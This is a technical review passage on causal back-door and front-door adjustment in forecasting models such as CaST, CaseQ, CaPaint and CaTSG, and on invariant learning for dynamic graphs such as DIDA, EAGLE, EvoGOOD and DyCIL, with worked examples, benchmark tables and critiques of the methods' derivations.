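Invariant training discards inputs whose relation to the target changes between environments. Other methods keep those inputs and treat the environment as a variable. They estimate how the target depends on the inputs within each environment, then average over the environments, which is called *back-door adjustment*. This adjustment is easy to apply when the environment has been recorded. In most forecasting methods that invoke it, a neural network has to infer the environment from the inputs, and its computation can be closer to an ordinary forecast than to the adjustment formula.

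### The formula and its conditions

Suppose that the environment $E$ influences both $X$ and $Y$, and that $X$ also influences $Y$. Besides the direct path $X \to Y$ there is then a *back-door path*, $X \leftarrow E \to Y$, which starts with an arrow into $X$. An ordinary forecast uses both paths. Split by environment, it is

$$P(Y\mid X=x)=\sum_e P(Y\mid x,e)\,P(e\mid x)$$

The effect of setting $X$ to $x$ takes three steps to derive:

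$$\begin{aligned}P(Y\mid do(x)) &= \sum_e P(Y\mid do(x),e)\,P(e\mid do(x))\\ &= \sum_e P(Y\mid do(x),e)\,P(e)\\ &= \sum_e P(Y\mid x,e)\,P(e)\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the probability by environment. The second holds because $X$ doesn't affect the environment, so setting $X$ can't change it. The third holds because no back-door path is open within a single environment, so the outcome has the same distribution whether $X$ happened to equal $x$ or was set to $x$.

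The ordinary and adjusted forecasts therefore differ only in how they weight the environments. The ordinary forecast weights each environment by how likely it is given the input, $P(e\mid x)$, while the adjusted forecast uses how common it is overall, $P(e)$.

The derivation, and its use on real data, require four things:

- $E$ blocks every back-door path. If a second unrecorded cause influences both $X$ and $Y$, the adjusted estimate is still biased.
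- $E$ is not an effect of $X$. Otherwise the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to measure.
- Someone has measured $E$.
- Every environment occurs with every value of $X$. Where a combination never occurs, the data contain no estimate of $P(Y\mid x,e)$.

The first two make up the *back-door criterion*, which *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) applies to forecasting models. A model trained with squared error learns the average outcome given its inputs. If those inputs include a set of variables that meets the criterion, the difference between the model's forecasts for two values of $X$, with the other inputs held fixed, is a causal effect. Averaging over $E$ matters when $E$ is not available to the forecaster.

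### Discounts and warm weather

An ice-cream shop wants to predict whether a week's sales will be high ($Y=1$). It knows whether it is running a discount ($X=1$). Half of the weeks in its records were warm ($E=1$), and it ran a discount in 80% of the warm weeks and 20% of the cold ones. The chance of high sales was:

| | No discount | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Cold week | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Warm week | 0.5 | 0.7 |

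A discount adds 20 percentage points in either kind of week. ERM, trained on discounts alone, predicts $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=0.62$ with a discount and $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.1=0.18$ without one. This 44-point gap is more than twice the true effect because discounts are more common in warm weeks. The adjusted predictor gives each kind of week a weight of 0.5 and predicts 0.50 with a discount and 0.30 without one.

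An owner deciding whether to run a discount needs the adjusted figures. For forecasting, the better choice depends on what changes. Suppose that in one later period 90% of weeks are warm and the discount policy stays the same. In another, half the weeks are still warm, but the shop runs discounts in 20% of warm weeks and 80% of cold ones. The table gives the mean squared error of each forecast, measured against the true chance of high sales given the discount in that period.

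| Period | True chance with and without a discount | ERM | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.62, 0.18 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 90% of weeks warm | 0.69, 0.38 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Discounts moved to cold weeks | 0.38, 0.42 | 0.058 | 0.014 |

Adjustment protects against a change in the link between the environment and the input, but not against a change in how common the environments are, because the adjusted predictor still gives warm weeks a weight of one half. ERM at least treats a discount as evidence of warm weather, which is usually correct in the warm period.

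A shop with a thermometer needs neither, because it can read the forecast from the first table, which stays the same under both changes. Measured against the true chance given the discount *and* the weather, this forecast has no error in any period. The adjusted forecast has an error of 0.040 in all three, since it is always 20 points too high or too low. ERM's error is 0.026 in the first two periods and 0.083 in the third. ERM beats the adjusted forecast as long as the shop's discounts match the weather (a discount when it is warm, none when it is cold) in more than 65% of weeks.

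If the environment isn't recorded at test time, a model may still be able to infer it from a batch of unlabelled inputs. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) trains a network to summarise the inputs from a new environment and weight each non-causal input based on that summary. Inputs known to be causes always keep their full weight. In the shop's case, this could work for the first change but not the second. If discounts rise from 50% to 74% of weeks under the old policy, then 90% of weeks must be warm. When the shop moves its discounts to cold weeks, it still offers them in 50% of weeks, so a model can't detect the change from discounts alone.

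### When the environment is on record

Researchers first used the formula for robust prediction on text. Landeiro and Culotta showed in 2016 that the formula can make a classifier more robust, according to *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017). In one example, gender and location are correlated in the training data, and the classifier should ignore that correlation.

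*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the same idea to clinical notes from two sources, the University of Washington and the MIMIC database of hospital records. The classifier receives the words of a note and two features that indicate its source. A scaling factor on these features controls how much the classifier relies on the source rather than the words. The adjustment then sums over both sources, using their shares in the training set as $P(e)$.

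*Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a test for such classifiers that keeps each source's share the same in training and test data and varies how much more common the positive label is in one source than in the other. A regression then measures how performance depends on the size of this change, and a slope of zero means the classifier is robust to it. This shift resembles the shop's change of policy, where adjustment has the advantage. Because the shares never change, the test does not cover the case in which the shop's adjusted forecast did worse than ERM.

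The derivation also has a gap when the label influences the words, as a patient's condition influences what a doctor writes. In that case, $P(y\mid x,e)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid y,e)\,P(y\mid e)$, so changing $P(y\mid e)$ changes $P(y\mid x,e)$, which the formula treats as stable. Any robustness in this setting is therefore an empirical finding that the derivation doesn't guarantee.

*Controlling for Unobserved Confounds* also covers the case where the confounder is missing from the training data, and uses a separate classifier to predict it. The classifier's errors then affect the adjustment. Forecasting methods usually can't train such a classifier, because they have no labelled environments.

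### CaST, a codebook of environments

Xia, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering Spatio-Temporal Graph Forecasting*, propose CaST, a network that forecasts readings at many connected sensors, such as traffic detectors or air-quality stations. It takes the last 24 readings from each sensor and predicts the next 24. Xia and colleagues assume two independent confounders: a temporal environment, such as the weather, and the spatial context around each sensor. They use back-door adjustment for the first and another formula, front-door adjustment, for the second. The network works as follows:

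1. A convolutional network turns the readings into hidden features.
2. Two encoders split these features. The environment encoder applies convolutions of several widths and averages over time, because seasons and policies act slowly and on the whole series. The *entity* encoder, meant for the invariant part, uses a Fourier transform to find periodic patterns and self-attention to relate time steps to one another.
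3. A *codebook* holds $K$ learned vectors, one for each environment. During training, CaST replaces the environment features of each sensor with the nearest vector in the codebook.
4. A penalty discourages the two sets of features from sharing information. A classifier tries to guess the environment from the entity features, and the penalty grows when it succeeds.
5. A graph convolution on the links between sensors estimates how strongly they influence one another and filters the entity features accordingly.
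6. A predictor receives the environment vector and the filtered entity features and makes the forecast.

Gradients can't pass through the choice of the nearest vector, so training copies them past this step to the environment encoder. Two further loss terms pull the codebook vectors and the encoder's outputs towards each other. The final codebooks had 20 vectors for traffic, 10 for air quality in Beijing and 3 for air quality in Guangzhou.

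Xia and colleagues want the classifier to give all environments equal probability, but the shared-information penalty as printed does not achieve this. Training minimises the penalty, which is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct environment, so it is lowest when that probability is zero. With two environments, a classifier that is always wrong still in effect identifies the correct one, because it is always the one the classifier didn't pick.

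At test time, CaST gives every vector in the codebook a weight between 0 and 1, according to how likely the sensor's environment features are to belong to it. It then passes the weighted average to the predictor, instead of a single vector as in training. Xia and colleagues intend these averages to represent unseen environments. If one vector represents hot weather with low pressure and another represents cold weather with high pressure, an average of the two could represent a mild day.

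### The weights in the formula and the weights in the model

Back-door adjustment weights the environments by $P(e)$, which is the same for every input. CaST uses weights $q(e\mid x)$ that depend on the input. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\sum_e P(Y\mid x,e)\,q(e\mid x)$$

If $q$ is accurate, this equals $P(Y\mid x)$, the ordinary forecast that ERM estimates. In the shop example, changing the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2 moves the forecast from the adjusted value of 0.50 back to 0.62.

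CaST also differs from the formula by averaging the environment vectors and then making a single forecast, rather than making one forecast per environment and averaging the forecasts. The two methods give the same result only if the forecast is linear in the vector. Training also used only unblended vectors, so it included no examples in which a vector halfway between hot and cold meant mild.

CaST can still forecast well despite these problems. It uses its weights to try to recognise current conditions, and the shop example shows that knowing the environment is better than adjusting for it. A day of readings probably also reveals more about the season than a discount does about the weather. At one Beijing station, one codebook vector became much more frequent in the test months of November and December. The hours assigned to it were cold and had high air pressure, although CaST had received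 no weather data.

The causal explanation is harder to defend. If CaST gains accuracy by recognising the season, it is using the link between season and readings that adjustment is supposed to remove, and its accuracy could fall if that link changed. One could test this by making a forecast with each codebook vector, taking an average of the forecasts weighted by how often each vector occurred in training, and comparing the result with CaST's own forecast. Xia and colleagues ran one experiment without the environment features, but did not make this comparison.

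It is also unclear whether true adjustment would suit the task. Adjustment helps when the link between environment and input changes but the target's dependence on both stays the same, as when the shop adopts a new discount policy. But when a model predicts a series from its own past, each target later becomes an input, so a change in how winter affects pollution readings would probably alter both the link and the target's dependence.

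### How much CaST improves forecasts

The table compares CaST's mean absolute error with that of the best competing method, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | CaST | Best competitor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS08 (traffic, San Bernardino) | 16.44 | 17.06 | 3.6% |
| AIR-BJ (air quality, Beijing) | 22.90 | 23.43 | 2.3% |
| AIR-GZ (air quality, Guangzhou) | 12.36 | 12.43 | 0.6% |

In Guangzhou the difference is smaller than the competitor's standard deviation between runs (0.11). PEMS08 covers only July and August 2016, and the test set is a tenth of that, about six days, so results on it are weak evidence about seasons or policy changes. Beijing is a better test because the model was trained on January to August 2019 and tested on November and December.

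The nine competitors were a historical average, a vector autoregression and seven neural networks for sensor graphs. None was a method for out-of-distribution generalisation, so the comparison can't show whether IRM, or the input normalisation that accounted for nearly all of FOIL's gain, would have done as well.

Other results suggest that the environment codebook is not the main source of the improvement. Removing the environment features did much less harm than removing the entity features. When Xia and colleagues replaced the convolution on links between sensors with each of two more common techniques, the error in Beijing rose to 23.77 and 24.28, worse than the best competitor's 23.43, even though both versions still had the codebook. CaST's lead on PEMS08 also shrank at longer range, and three competitors had a lower root mean squared error for the last 8 of the 24 steps.

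Xia and colleagues name the finite codebook as a limitation. There may be infinitely many temporal environments, and conditions that change continuously are hard to sort into a fixed number of types. They suggest modelling continuous environments in future work.

### CaseQ, weights pulled towards the average

CaseQ is an earlier method designed to stay closer to the formula. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Sequential Event Prediction* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to predict the next event in a sequence, such as a customer's next purchase. In the paper's example, customers buy ice cream and beach T-shirts in summer. A model trained on summer data learns to recommend T-shirts to anyone who buys ice cream, and it still does so in winter, when an ice-cream buyer is more likely to be a dessert lover.

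Write $S$ for the past events and $C$ for the unrecorded context, here the season. The back-door formula requires a sum over contexts weighted by $P(C)$, but neither the contexts nor their frequencies are known. Yang and colleagues therefore introduce a distribution $Q(C\mid S)$, which a network computes from the past events, and maximise a lower bound:

$$\log P(Y\mid do(S)) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(C\mid S)}\big[\log P(Y\mid S,C)\big]-D_{KL}\big(Q(C\mid S)\,\|\,P(C)\big)$$

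The first term rewards accurate predictions under the inferred contexts. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises weights that differ from the overall frequencies $P(C)$; CaST's loss has no such term.

In the bound, $Q$ is needed only for training. At forecast time, the formula would average over $P(C)$, but CaseQ still uses $Q(C\mid S)$. A setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the second term and so how far CaseQ departs from an ordinary forecast. In the shop example, the forecast for a week with a discount would be 0.62 with accurate weights and no penalty, and would move towards 0.50 as the penalty grew.

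Yang and colleagues roughly approximate the context frequencies by feeding randomly generated event sequences to the network and averaging the resulting weights. This average shows which contexts the network gives the most weight when the input is uninformative, which may not match how often contexts such as winter or summer occur.

CaseQ uses several layers, each with $K$ parallel subnetworks, instead of a codebook. At every layer it weights the subnetworks according to the sequence so far. A context corresponds to one path through the layers, so $D$ layers give $K^D$ contexts, and contexts can share subnetworks. For example, three layers of four subnetworks each would give 64 contexts from 12 subnetworks. Yang and colleagues found that adding contexts improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it, presumably through overfitting.

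The CaseQ experiments tested for drift by measuring how accuracy fell as more events separated the training data from the event to predict. On the MovieLens film ratings, with a self-attention network as the base model, the ranking score (higher is better) fell from 0.453 to 0.384 when the gap grew from 0 to 30 events. With CaseQ, it fell from 0.462 to 0.429. The gain from CaseQ therefore grew from 0.009 to 0.045, as one would expect from a method that helps with drift.

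CaseQ is also larger than its base models, so Yang and colleagues compared it with two ensembles of the same size on two other datasets. The ensembles did little better than single models, so size is unlikely to explain CaseQ's advantage on those datasets. The test is weaker than a true time split because it divides each sequence by position rather than by date, so one customer's test events may be older than another customer's training events.

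Both CaseQ and CaST learn their environments without labels, so the data alone don't establish that those environments are the true confounders. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to say what a learned context means in the real world.

### Impossible combinations and the front door

The formula pairs every input with every environment, including pairs that cannot occur. To adjust a forecast made from readings in a July heatwave, a model has to predict what would follow the same readings in a January snowstorm. No data exists for that case, so the network has to extrapolate. When each input consists of 24 readings from each of 170 traffic detectors, hardly any input occurs twice, let alone in every environment.

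In *Causal Deciphering and Inpainting in Spatio-Temporal Dynamics via Diffusion Model*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) criticize NuwaDynamics, a method that creates extra training data by altering the parts of an image it classifies as environmental. They argue that going through all environments takes a lot of computation and is likely to produce scenarios that don't exist. They propose *front-door adjustment* instead.

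The front door is a *mediator* $M$, a variable through which $X$ acts on $Y$. Nobody needs to record the confounder if $X$ influences $Y$ only through $M$, nothing influences both $X$ and $M$, and $X$ blocks every back-door path from $M$ to $Y$. Then

$$P(Y\mid do(x))=\sum_m P(m\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(Y\mid m,x')\,P(x')$$

The inner sum is a back-door adjustment for the effect of $M$ on $Y$, with $X$ as the confounder. The outer sum accounts for the effect of $X$ on $M$.

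Suppose that the shop's discounts work only through a leaflet. The shop sends it in 75% of weeks with a discount and, by mistake, in 25% of the others, whatever the weather. The shop has no record of the weather, but it knows how often sales were high:

| | No leaflet | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a discount | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Weeks with a discount | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Half of all weeks had a discount, so the inner sum is the plain average of each column, 0.20 without a leaflet and 0.60 with one. The outer sum is $0.75\times0.60+0.25\times0.20=0.50$ with a discount and 0.30 without one. Back-door adjustment gave the same figures when the weather was known. The figures also have the same drawback when used as forecasts, because front-door adjustment does not require measuring the environment but still estimates the effect of an intervention.

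Duan and colleagues' method, CaPaint, constructs a mediator from images such as weather maps. A transformer learns to reconstruct each image, and CaPaint treats the patches that receive the least attention as environment. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then erases these patches and fills them in to match the rest of the image. The completed image serves as the mediator and is added to the training data.

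The filled-in images should look more realistic than arbitrary mixtures, but two steps in the causal argument are weak. First, a patch that is unimportant for reconstructing today's image can still influence tomorrow's weather. Second, the model generates the completed image, which can affect the model's forecast but not the weather itself, so the image isn't a mediator in the process that produces the target. The same objection applies to CaST's filtered entity features, which Xia and colleagues treat as the mediator for spatial context. They don't use front-door adjustment for the temporal environment because future conditions could also influence the mediator.

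*Causal Spatio-Temporal Prediction* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes both CaPaint and NuwaDynamics in a later comparison. Their mean absolute errors were equal on two of four datasets (2.49 and 0.18) and differed by 0.02 on the other two, where CaPaint's were 3.74 and 3.54 and NuwaDynamics's were 3.72 and 3.56. Avoiding impossible environments therefore made almost no difference to accuracy there. CaPaint has a clearer advantage in the amount of computation it needs, which by Duan and colleagues' analysis grows roughly in proportion to the number of environmental patches rather than exponentially.

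### Methods since 2025

Huang and colleagues' own method, E²-CSTP, adds images and text to the sensor readings. It assumes that a hidden confounder $S$ remains even when the images $I$ and the text $T$ are known, and starts from a conditional version of the back-door formula:

$$P(Y\mid do(x),I,T)=\int P(Y\mid x,s,I,T)\,P(s\mid I,T)\,ds$$

These weights are a sensible compromise because they can depend on current conditions, such as a reported road closure, without depending on the readings $x$. But the network rescales the readings by a learned function of the confounder $S$, the images and the text instead of computing the integral. Training pushes the result to stay the same when $S$ changes. A function that ignored $S$ would meet this requirement and still leave the confounder's influence in the readings.

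On data split in time order, E²-CSTP had the lowest error on all four datasets. Its largest reduction in mean absolute error, 9.7% relative to the second-best method, was on bicycle traffic in New York. That dataset contains no images or text, so using them for adjustment can't explain that reduction.

*Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares its first author with CaST, applies back-door adjustment to generating time series. Its method, CaTSG, can generate, for example, the traffic $Y$ that would occur near a school if the temperature $X$ were high. Summer holidays are a confounder here because they coincide with heat and reduce commuting.

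CaTSG is a diffusion model. At each step it needs the *score*, the gradient of the log-density of the series it is generating. It averages the scores for $K$ environments with the weights $P(e\mid x,y)$. Here some dependence on the data is correct, because the score of a mixture gives more weight to the components that better explain the current series. What matters is how common each environment is taken to be beforehand:

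$$\text{back-door weights} \propto p(y\mid x,e)\,P(e), \qquad P(e\mid x,y) \propto p(y\mid x,e)\,P(e\mid x)$$

With exact weights of the second kind, the average is the score of the ordinary distribution $P(Y\mid X)$. The model therefore differs from the formula again, because it uses $P(e\mid x)$ instead of $P(e)$.

CaTSG uses the same approximation for counterfactual questions, where the second kind of weights is appropriate. To estimate how much traffic there would have been if a particular hot holiday had been cool, the model should first infer from the observed traffic and temperature that the day was a holiday, then keep that fixed while changing the temperature. The 2025 paper reports accurate counterfactuals on synthetic data, where the right answer is known. For real data it can offer only case studies, because nobody observes what would have happened.

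CaTSG still reduces a continuous environment to $K$ learned vectors, a limitation it shares with CaST (2023). *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* also derives its objective from back-door adjustment, but it describes the environment at each time by a mean and a variance and samples from that distribution. This allows gradual drift but leaves open whether to weight environments by their overall distribution or by one that depends on the input.

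## Replacing unstable patterns in graphs that change over time

A *dynamic graph* represents a network whose links change over time as a series of snapshots $\mathcal{G}_1,\dots,\mathcal{G}_T$, each with its own nodes, links and node features. COLLAB, a dataset that several papers in this area use, has 16 snapshots of academic publishing between 1990 and 2006. Its nodes are researchers, and a link means that two of them wrote a paper together.

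Two tasks are common. In *link prediction*, a model uses past snapshots to forecast which pairs of researchers will publish together in the next one. In *node classification*, it assigns each node to a class, such as the venue where a paper appeared.

A model that has learned how database researchers choose their co-authors may do badly once many of them have moved to data mining, where habits of collaboration differ. Other patterns may last longer, such as triadic closure, the tendency of two people who share a co-author to work together later. The methods in this section try to keep these lasting patterns. Like CaST, they separate environment from signal inside a neural network, but they replace the environment with others instead of averaging over it.

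### Swapping the varying part

The methods share a recipe:

1. Encode each node's history, including its past neighbours.
2. Split the result into a part meant to be stable, $z_I$, and a part meant to vary, $z_V$.
3. Train a predictor $f$ on the stable part alone.
4. Replace $z_V$ with a substitute $s$, taken from another node or another time, and let a second predictor $g$ make a forecast from $z_I$ and $s$.
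5. Repeat with many substitutes, and penalise the model if the loss changes from one to the next.

With $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of substitutes, the training objective is

$$\min\;\; \ell\big(f(z_I),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\Big[\ell\big(g(z_I,s),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The second term, the *intervention loss*, resembles the variance penalty in V-REx but uses artificial swaps instead of known periods. Each swap leaves the stable part $z_I$ and the true label $y$ unchanged. After training, the model forecasts from $z_I$ alone.

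In a hypothetical example, two researchers share a co-author, which the network treats as stable, and both work in a growing field, which it treats as varying. They publish together in the next snapshot. If $g$ gives a joint paper a probability of 0.9, but only 0.6 after a swap puts the pair in a shrinking field, the log losses are 0.11 and 0.51, and the penalty is 0.041. If $g$ ignores the field and predicts 0.8 in both cases, the penalty is zero.

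### From observed patterns to sampled environments

DIDA was the earliest of these methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Graph Neural Networks Under Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift*, let each node attend to its neighbours in all snapshots so far. Attention gives every neighbour a weight, and DIDA computes two sets of weights from the same scores $a$:

$$m_I=\mathrm{softmax}(a),\qquad m_V=\mathrm{softmax}(-a)$$

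A neighbour that counts heavily towards the stable part therefore counts little towards the varying part. For the swaps, DIDA draws from a pool of the varying parts of all nodes at all times. One researcher's varying part from 1995 might be replaced with another's from 2001. Zhang and colleagues swap these summaries because altering the graph itself, node by node, would take too much computation. *Boosting long-term forecasting performance for continuous-time dynamic graph networks via data augmentation* (2023) criticises reversed attention as an overly simple model of what varies.

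DIDA's pool contains only patterns that have already occurred. *Environment-Aware Dynamic Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced EAGLE, which adds artificial ones. EAGLE gives each node several channels, intended for different kinds of relation, such as colleague or former classmate. It treats the channels whose values vary least over time as stable. A *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns a probability distribution from examples and can then generate new examples, learns the distribution of each channel's values in each snapshot. EAGLE then replaces the unstable patterns using a mixture of observed and generated samples.

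*Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvoGOOD, which extends EAGLE and comes from largely the same group. EvoGOOD uses a sequential autoencoder to model how the environment changes. The autoencoder infers one static factor for the whole sequence and a dynamic factor for each snapshot. A recurrent network predicts each dynamic factor from the earlier ones, so EvoGOOD can generate environments for the next few snapshots as well as past ones. To separate the static factor from the dynamic ones, training requires the static factor to stay nearly the same when the snapshots are shuffled.

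DyCIL, the method in *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning*, splits the graph before summarising it. It scores every link and keeps the highest-scoring share $r$ in each snapshot as the "causal subgraph", with $r$ between 0.1 and 0.4 depending on the dataset. An analyst can inspect which links it kept. DyCIL infers a distribution of environments from the remaining links and samples from it. It then multiplies the prediction scores from the causal subgraph by a factor between 0 and 1 computed from the sampled environment, and penalises the variance of the resulting loss.

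### Tests on a field left out of training

In their tests on real data, Zhang and colleagues removed one category of data and split the rest by date. Later papers follow this design. In COLLAB, the removed category is data mining. In ACT, a 30-day record of student actions on an online-course platform, the removed category is one of five clusters of actions. Yelp covers 24 months of customer reviews.

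The test on the remaining fields is an ordinary time split because its snapshots are later than the training data, though the papers label it "without" distribution shift. The test "with" shift uses links from the missing field, so a loss of accuracy there may be due more to the change of field than to the passage of time. The first test is more relevant to an analyst who expects the same fields next year.

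The table gives the AUC in percent, which is the chance that a model scores a real link above a pair of nodes without a link. Guessing gives 50%. DySAT is an ordinary network for dynamic graphs. DyCIL's scores come from its own paper, and the others come from Yuan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues.

| Method | COLLAB, known fields | COLLAB, missing field | Yelp, known | Yelp, missing | ACT, known | ACT, missing |
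|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DySAT | 88.8 | 76.6 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 78.5 | 66.6 |
| Group DRO | 88.8 | 76.3 | 79.4 | 67.0 | 85.2 | 74.4 |
| DIDA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 75.9 | 89.8 | 78.6 |
| EAGLE | 92.5 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 92.4 | 82.7 |
| EvoGOOD | 93.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| DyCIL | 95.0 | 86.5 | – | – | 93.4 | 85.7 |

On the missing field, DIDA beats the better of the two methods above it by 4 to 9 points. EAGLE beats DIDA, its best competitor, by another 1.3 to 4.1 points. EvoGOOD beats EAGLE by 0.05 points on COLLAB, 1.5 on Yelp and 0.2 on ACT, all within the variation between runs. DyCIL beats its best competitor, OOD-Linker, a 2025 method that selects stable links, by 1.2 points on COLLAB but loses to it by 0.3 on ACT.

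A method whose advantage comes from stability should have a larger lead on the missing field than on the known ones. This is true of DIDA on Yelp, where it is slightly behind DySAT on known fields but almost 10 points ahead on the missing one. On ACT, however, it leads by 11 points on known fields and 12 on the missing one. Nearly all of that lead exists without the change of field, so DIDA may simply be a better network for these data. *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (2026) offers a similar explanation for transformers that process continuous streams of events. It finds that under large shifts they spread their attention over too many past neighbours, and that replacing only the attention module improved three existing models, without any swapping.

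Aminer is the only dataset that purely tests for change over time. DyCIL was trained on papers from 2001–2011 and predicted which of 20 venues published papers from 2015 onwards. The rise of deep learning in between may have changed what each venue published. DyCIL's accuracy was 53.0%, 54.3% and 45.9% in the three test years, which was 1.2 to 1.5 points above the best competitor and 3.0 to 4.6 points above the best ordinary network for dynamic graphs. IRM, V-REx and group DRO, all built on DySAT, scored within about half a point of DySAT itself. EAGLE ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card.

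Swapping probably explains little of DyCIL's lead on Aminer. The weight $\lambda$ on the intervention loss was 0.001 there, compared with 1 on COLLAB, so the loss likely contributed little to training. Link selection and the attention module are more likely sources of the lead, although removing the environment generator also lowered accuracy.

That last result comes from a chart without numerical values, and so do the corresponding results for EAGLE. When Yuan and colleagues restricted the swaps to observed samples, accuracy fell on all three datasets. Sun and colleagues give numerical results for adding their sequential autoencoder to EAGLE. On the missing fields, it raised the AUC by 0.04 points on COLLAB and 0.5 on both Yelp and ACT. Modelling how environments develop therefore made little difference on real data, although this comparison doesn't measure the value of generated samples,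 because EAGLE already had them.

### Tests with a planted pattern

The papers report larger effects on COLLAB data with added spurious features. Zhang and colleagues sampled pairs of researchers and constructed node features that reveal which pairs were sampled. A share $p$ of the sampled pairs are real links in the *next* snapshot. This share varies around 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 in training and around 0.1 in the test. At the highest level, a sampled pair is usually a real link in training but seldom one in the test, so a model that relies on the spurious features will do badly in the test.

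The table gives test AUC. *Spectral Invariant Learning for Dynamic Graphs under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents SILD, a method that looks for stable patterns in the frequencies of change rather than directly in the snapshots. SILD has two rows because two papers report different scores for it.

| Method | $p$ around 0.4 in training | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DySAT | 70.2 | 64.0 | 62.2 |
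| DIDA | 85.2 | 82.9 | 72.6 |
| SILD, in the DyCIL paper | 86.0 | 84.7 | 78.0 |
| SILD, in the EvoGOOD paper | 85.3 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| EAGLE | 88.3 | 87.3 | 82.3 |
| DyCIL | 91.0 | 87.7 | 83.3 |
| EvoGOOD | 93.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

EvoGOOD's scores hardly change with the strength of the planted pattern, as one would expect from a model that ignores it. But its training and test scores also agree to within 0.01 points at every level, which needs an explanation because the two sets cover different years. When Sun and colleagues added their two main components to EAGLE separately, its AUC at the highest level rose from 82.3 to 83.0 with one and 83.4 with the other. Neither component alone accounts for much of EvoGOOD's lead of almost 11 points over EAGLE. Sun and colleagues also describe EAGLE as the best baseline, but SILD scores higher in their table at this level, which reduces the lead over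 the best baseline to 7 points.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the relation between the whole graph and the target stays the same, so that only covariate shift occurs. The planted features change that relation, so they test DIDA on a shift that its theory doesn't cover. DIDA's large lead over DySAT therefore suggests that it can work outside its stated assumptions. But the test is also easy in one way, because the unstable information sits in a separate block of added features and the original features are unchanged. Real drift is seldom confined to separate features like this, and real features can't be made from next year's links.

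Other synthetic tests are closer to the methods' own assumptions. EAGLE identifies stable channels by their low variance, and Yuan and colleagues tested it on generated data in which the features belonging to stable environments vary only slightly and the others vary a lot. Its AUC rose from 54% to 65% as the share of stable environments increased, but this can't show whether low variance is a good sign of stability in other data. Sun and colleagues similarly tested EvoGOOD on features made from a static and a dynamic factor, the same two factors that its autoencoder infers.

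DyCIL was tested on synthetic graphs that contain small "house" shapes, where a node's class is its position in the house (top, middle or bottom). Trees, ladders and wheels surround the houses in training, and stars surround them in the test. DyCIL's accuracy in the three test snapshots was 82.7%, 81.1% and 79.0%, which is 4.8, 8.4 and 12.2 points higher than SILD's. As training went on, its causal subgraph contained more of the houses and its accuracy rose. This is good evidence that DyCIL can find a stable subgraph when there is one. But houses make up about 40% of each graph, and DyCIL was set to keep exactly 40% of the links, whereas the right share isn't known in advance for real data.

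Synthetic tests of this kind are useful for ruling out methods, since a method that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work when they don't. But passing them is little evidence of how often real networks meet those assumptions.

### What the penalty leaves unchecked

Like most invariant methods, these assume that the stable part $z_I$ is sufficient, meaning $Y \perp z_V \mid z_I$, and that its relation to the target is invariant. If such a split exists, a predictor that uses the right stable part will pass the swap test. But a predictor can also pass without using the right stable part, because the swaps replace only what the network has placed in the varying part $z_V$.

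In the earlier example, suppose the network also places the field in the *stable* part. The first predictor can then use it and give a probability of 0.9, which lowers its log loss from 0.22 to 0.11. No swap changes the field, so if the second predictor ignores the substitutes, the penalty is zero. If the field predicts links well in the training data, this false split has a lower total loss than the correct one. The intervention loss penalizes the model for relying on $z_V$, but not for relying on an unstable pattern inside $z_I$.

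The scores on planted features show that training doesn't always end in this false solution. The network's design may help to prevent it, but it also has gaps. DIDA adds the stable and varying parts together before passing them to the next layer. With more than one layer, a node's stable part can therefore contain its neighbours' varying parts, and swapping the node's own varying part doesn't remove them. *CGRL* notes that in graphs generally, a single node's stable component is hard to isolate because nodes constantly exchange information with their neighbours. DyCIL partly avoids this problem by passing messages only along the links it has kept.

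EAGLE relies on variance over time, and EvoGOOD uses it as a starting point that training adjusts. But a feature can vary widely and still have a stable relation to the target, as rainfall does in the river example. Conversely, a researcher's field may stay the same for ten years while its relation to collaboration changes.

The formal results don't close this gap. According to DyCIL's theorem, the right subgraph has the highest possible mutual information with the target. Under the paper's own assumption, though, the whole graph has just as much, so high mutual information can't single out the stable links. Limiting the share of links in the subgraph can exclude the whole graph, which is one reason setting $r$ to the true share helped so much in the house test. Yuan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues prove that their objectives limit the error in new environments, but their bounds average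 over the environments the autoencoder inferred, so they don't cover a later period that resembles none of those environments.

Another weakness of DyCIL is that its loss, as printed, has no term tying the sampled environments to the data. EAGLE and EvoGOOD tie their generated samples to the data by training autoencoders to reproduce observed patterns. DyCIL's loss only requires two learned distributions to agree with each other and the loss to vary little between samples. Training could satisfy both requirements by making all the samples nearly identical, in which case the swaps would test nothing.

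### Combinations that could not occur

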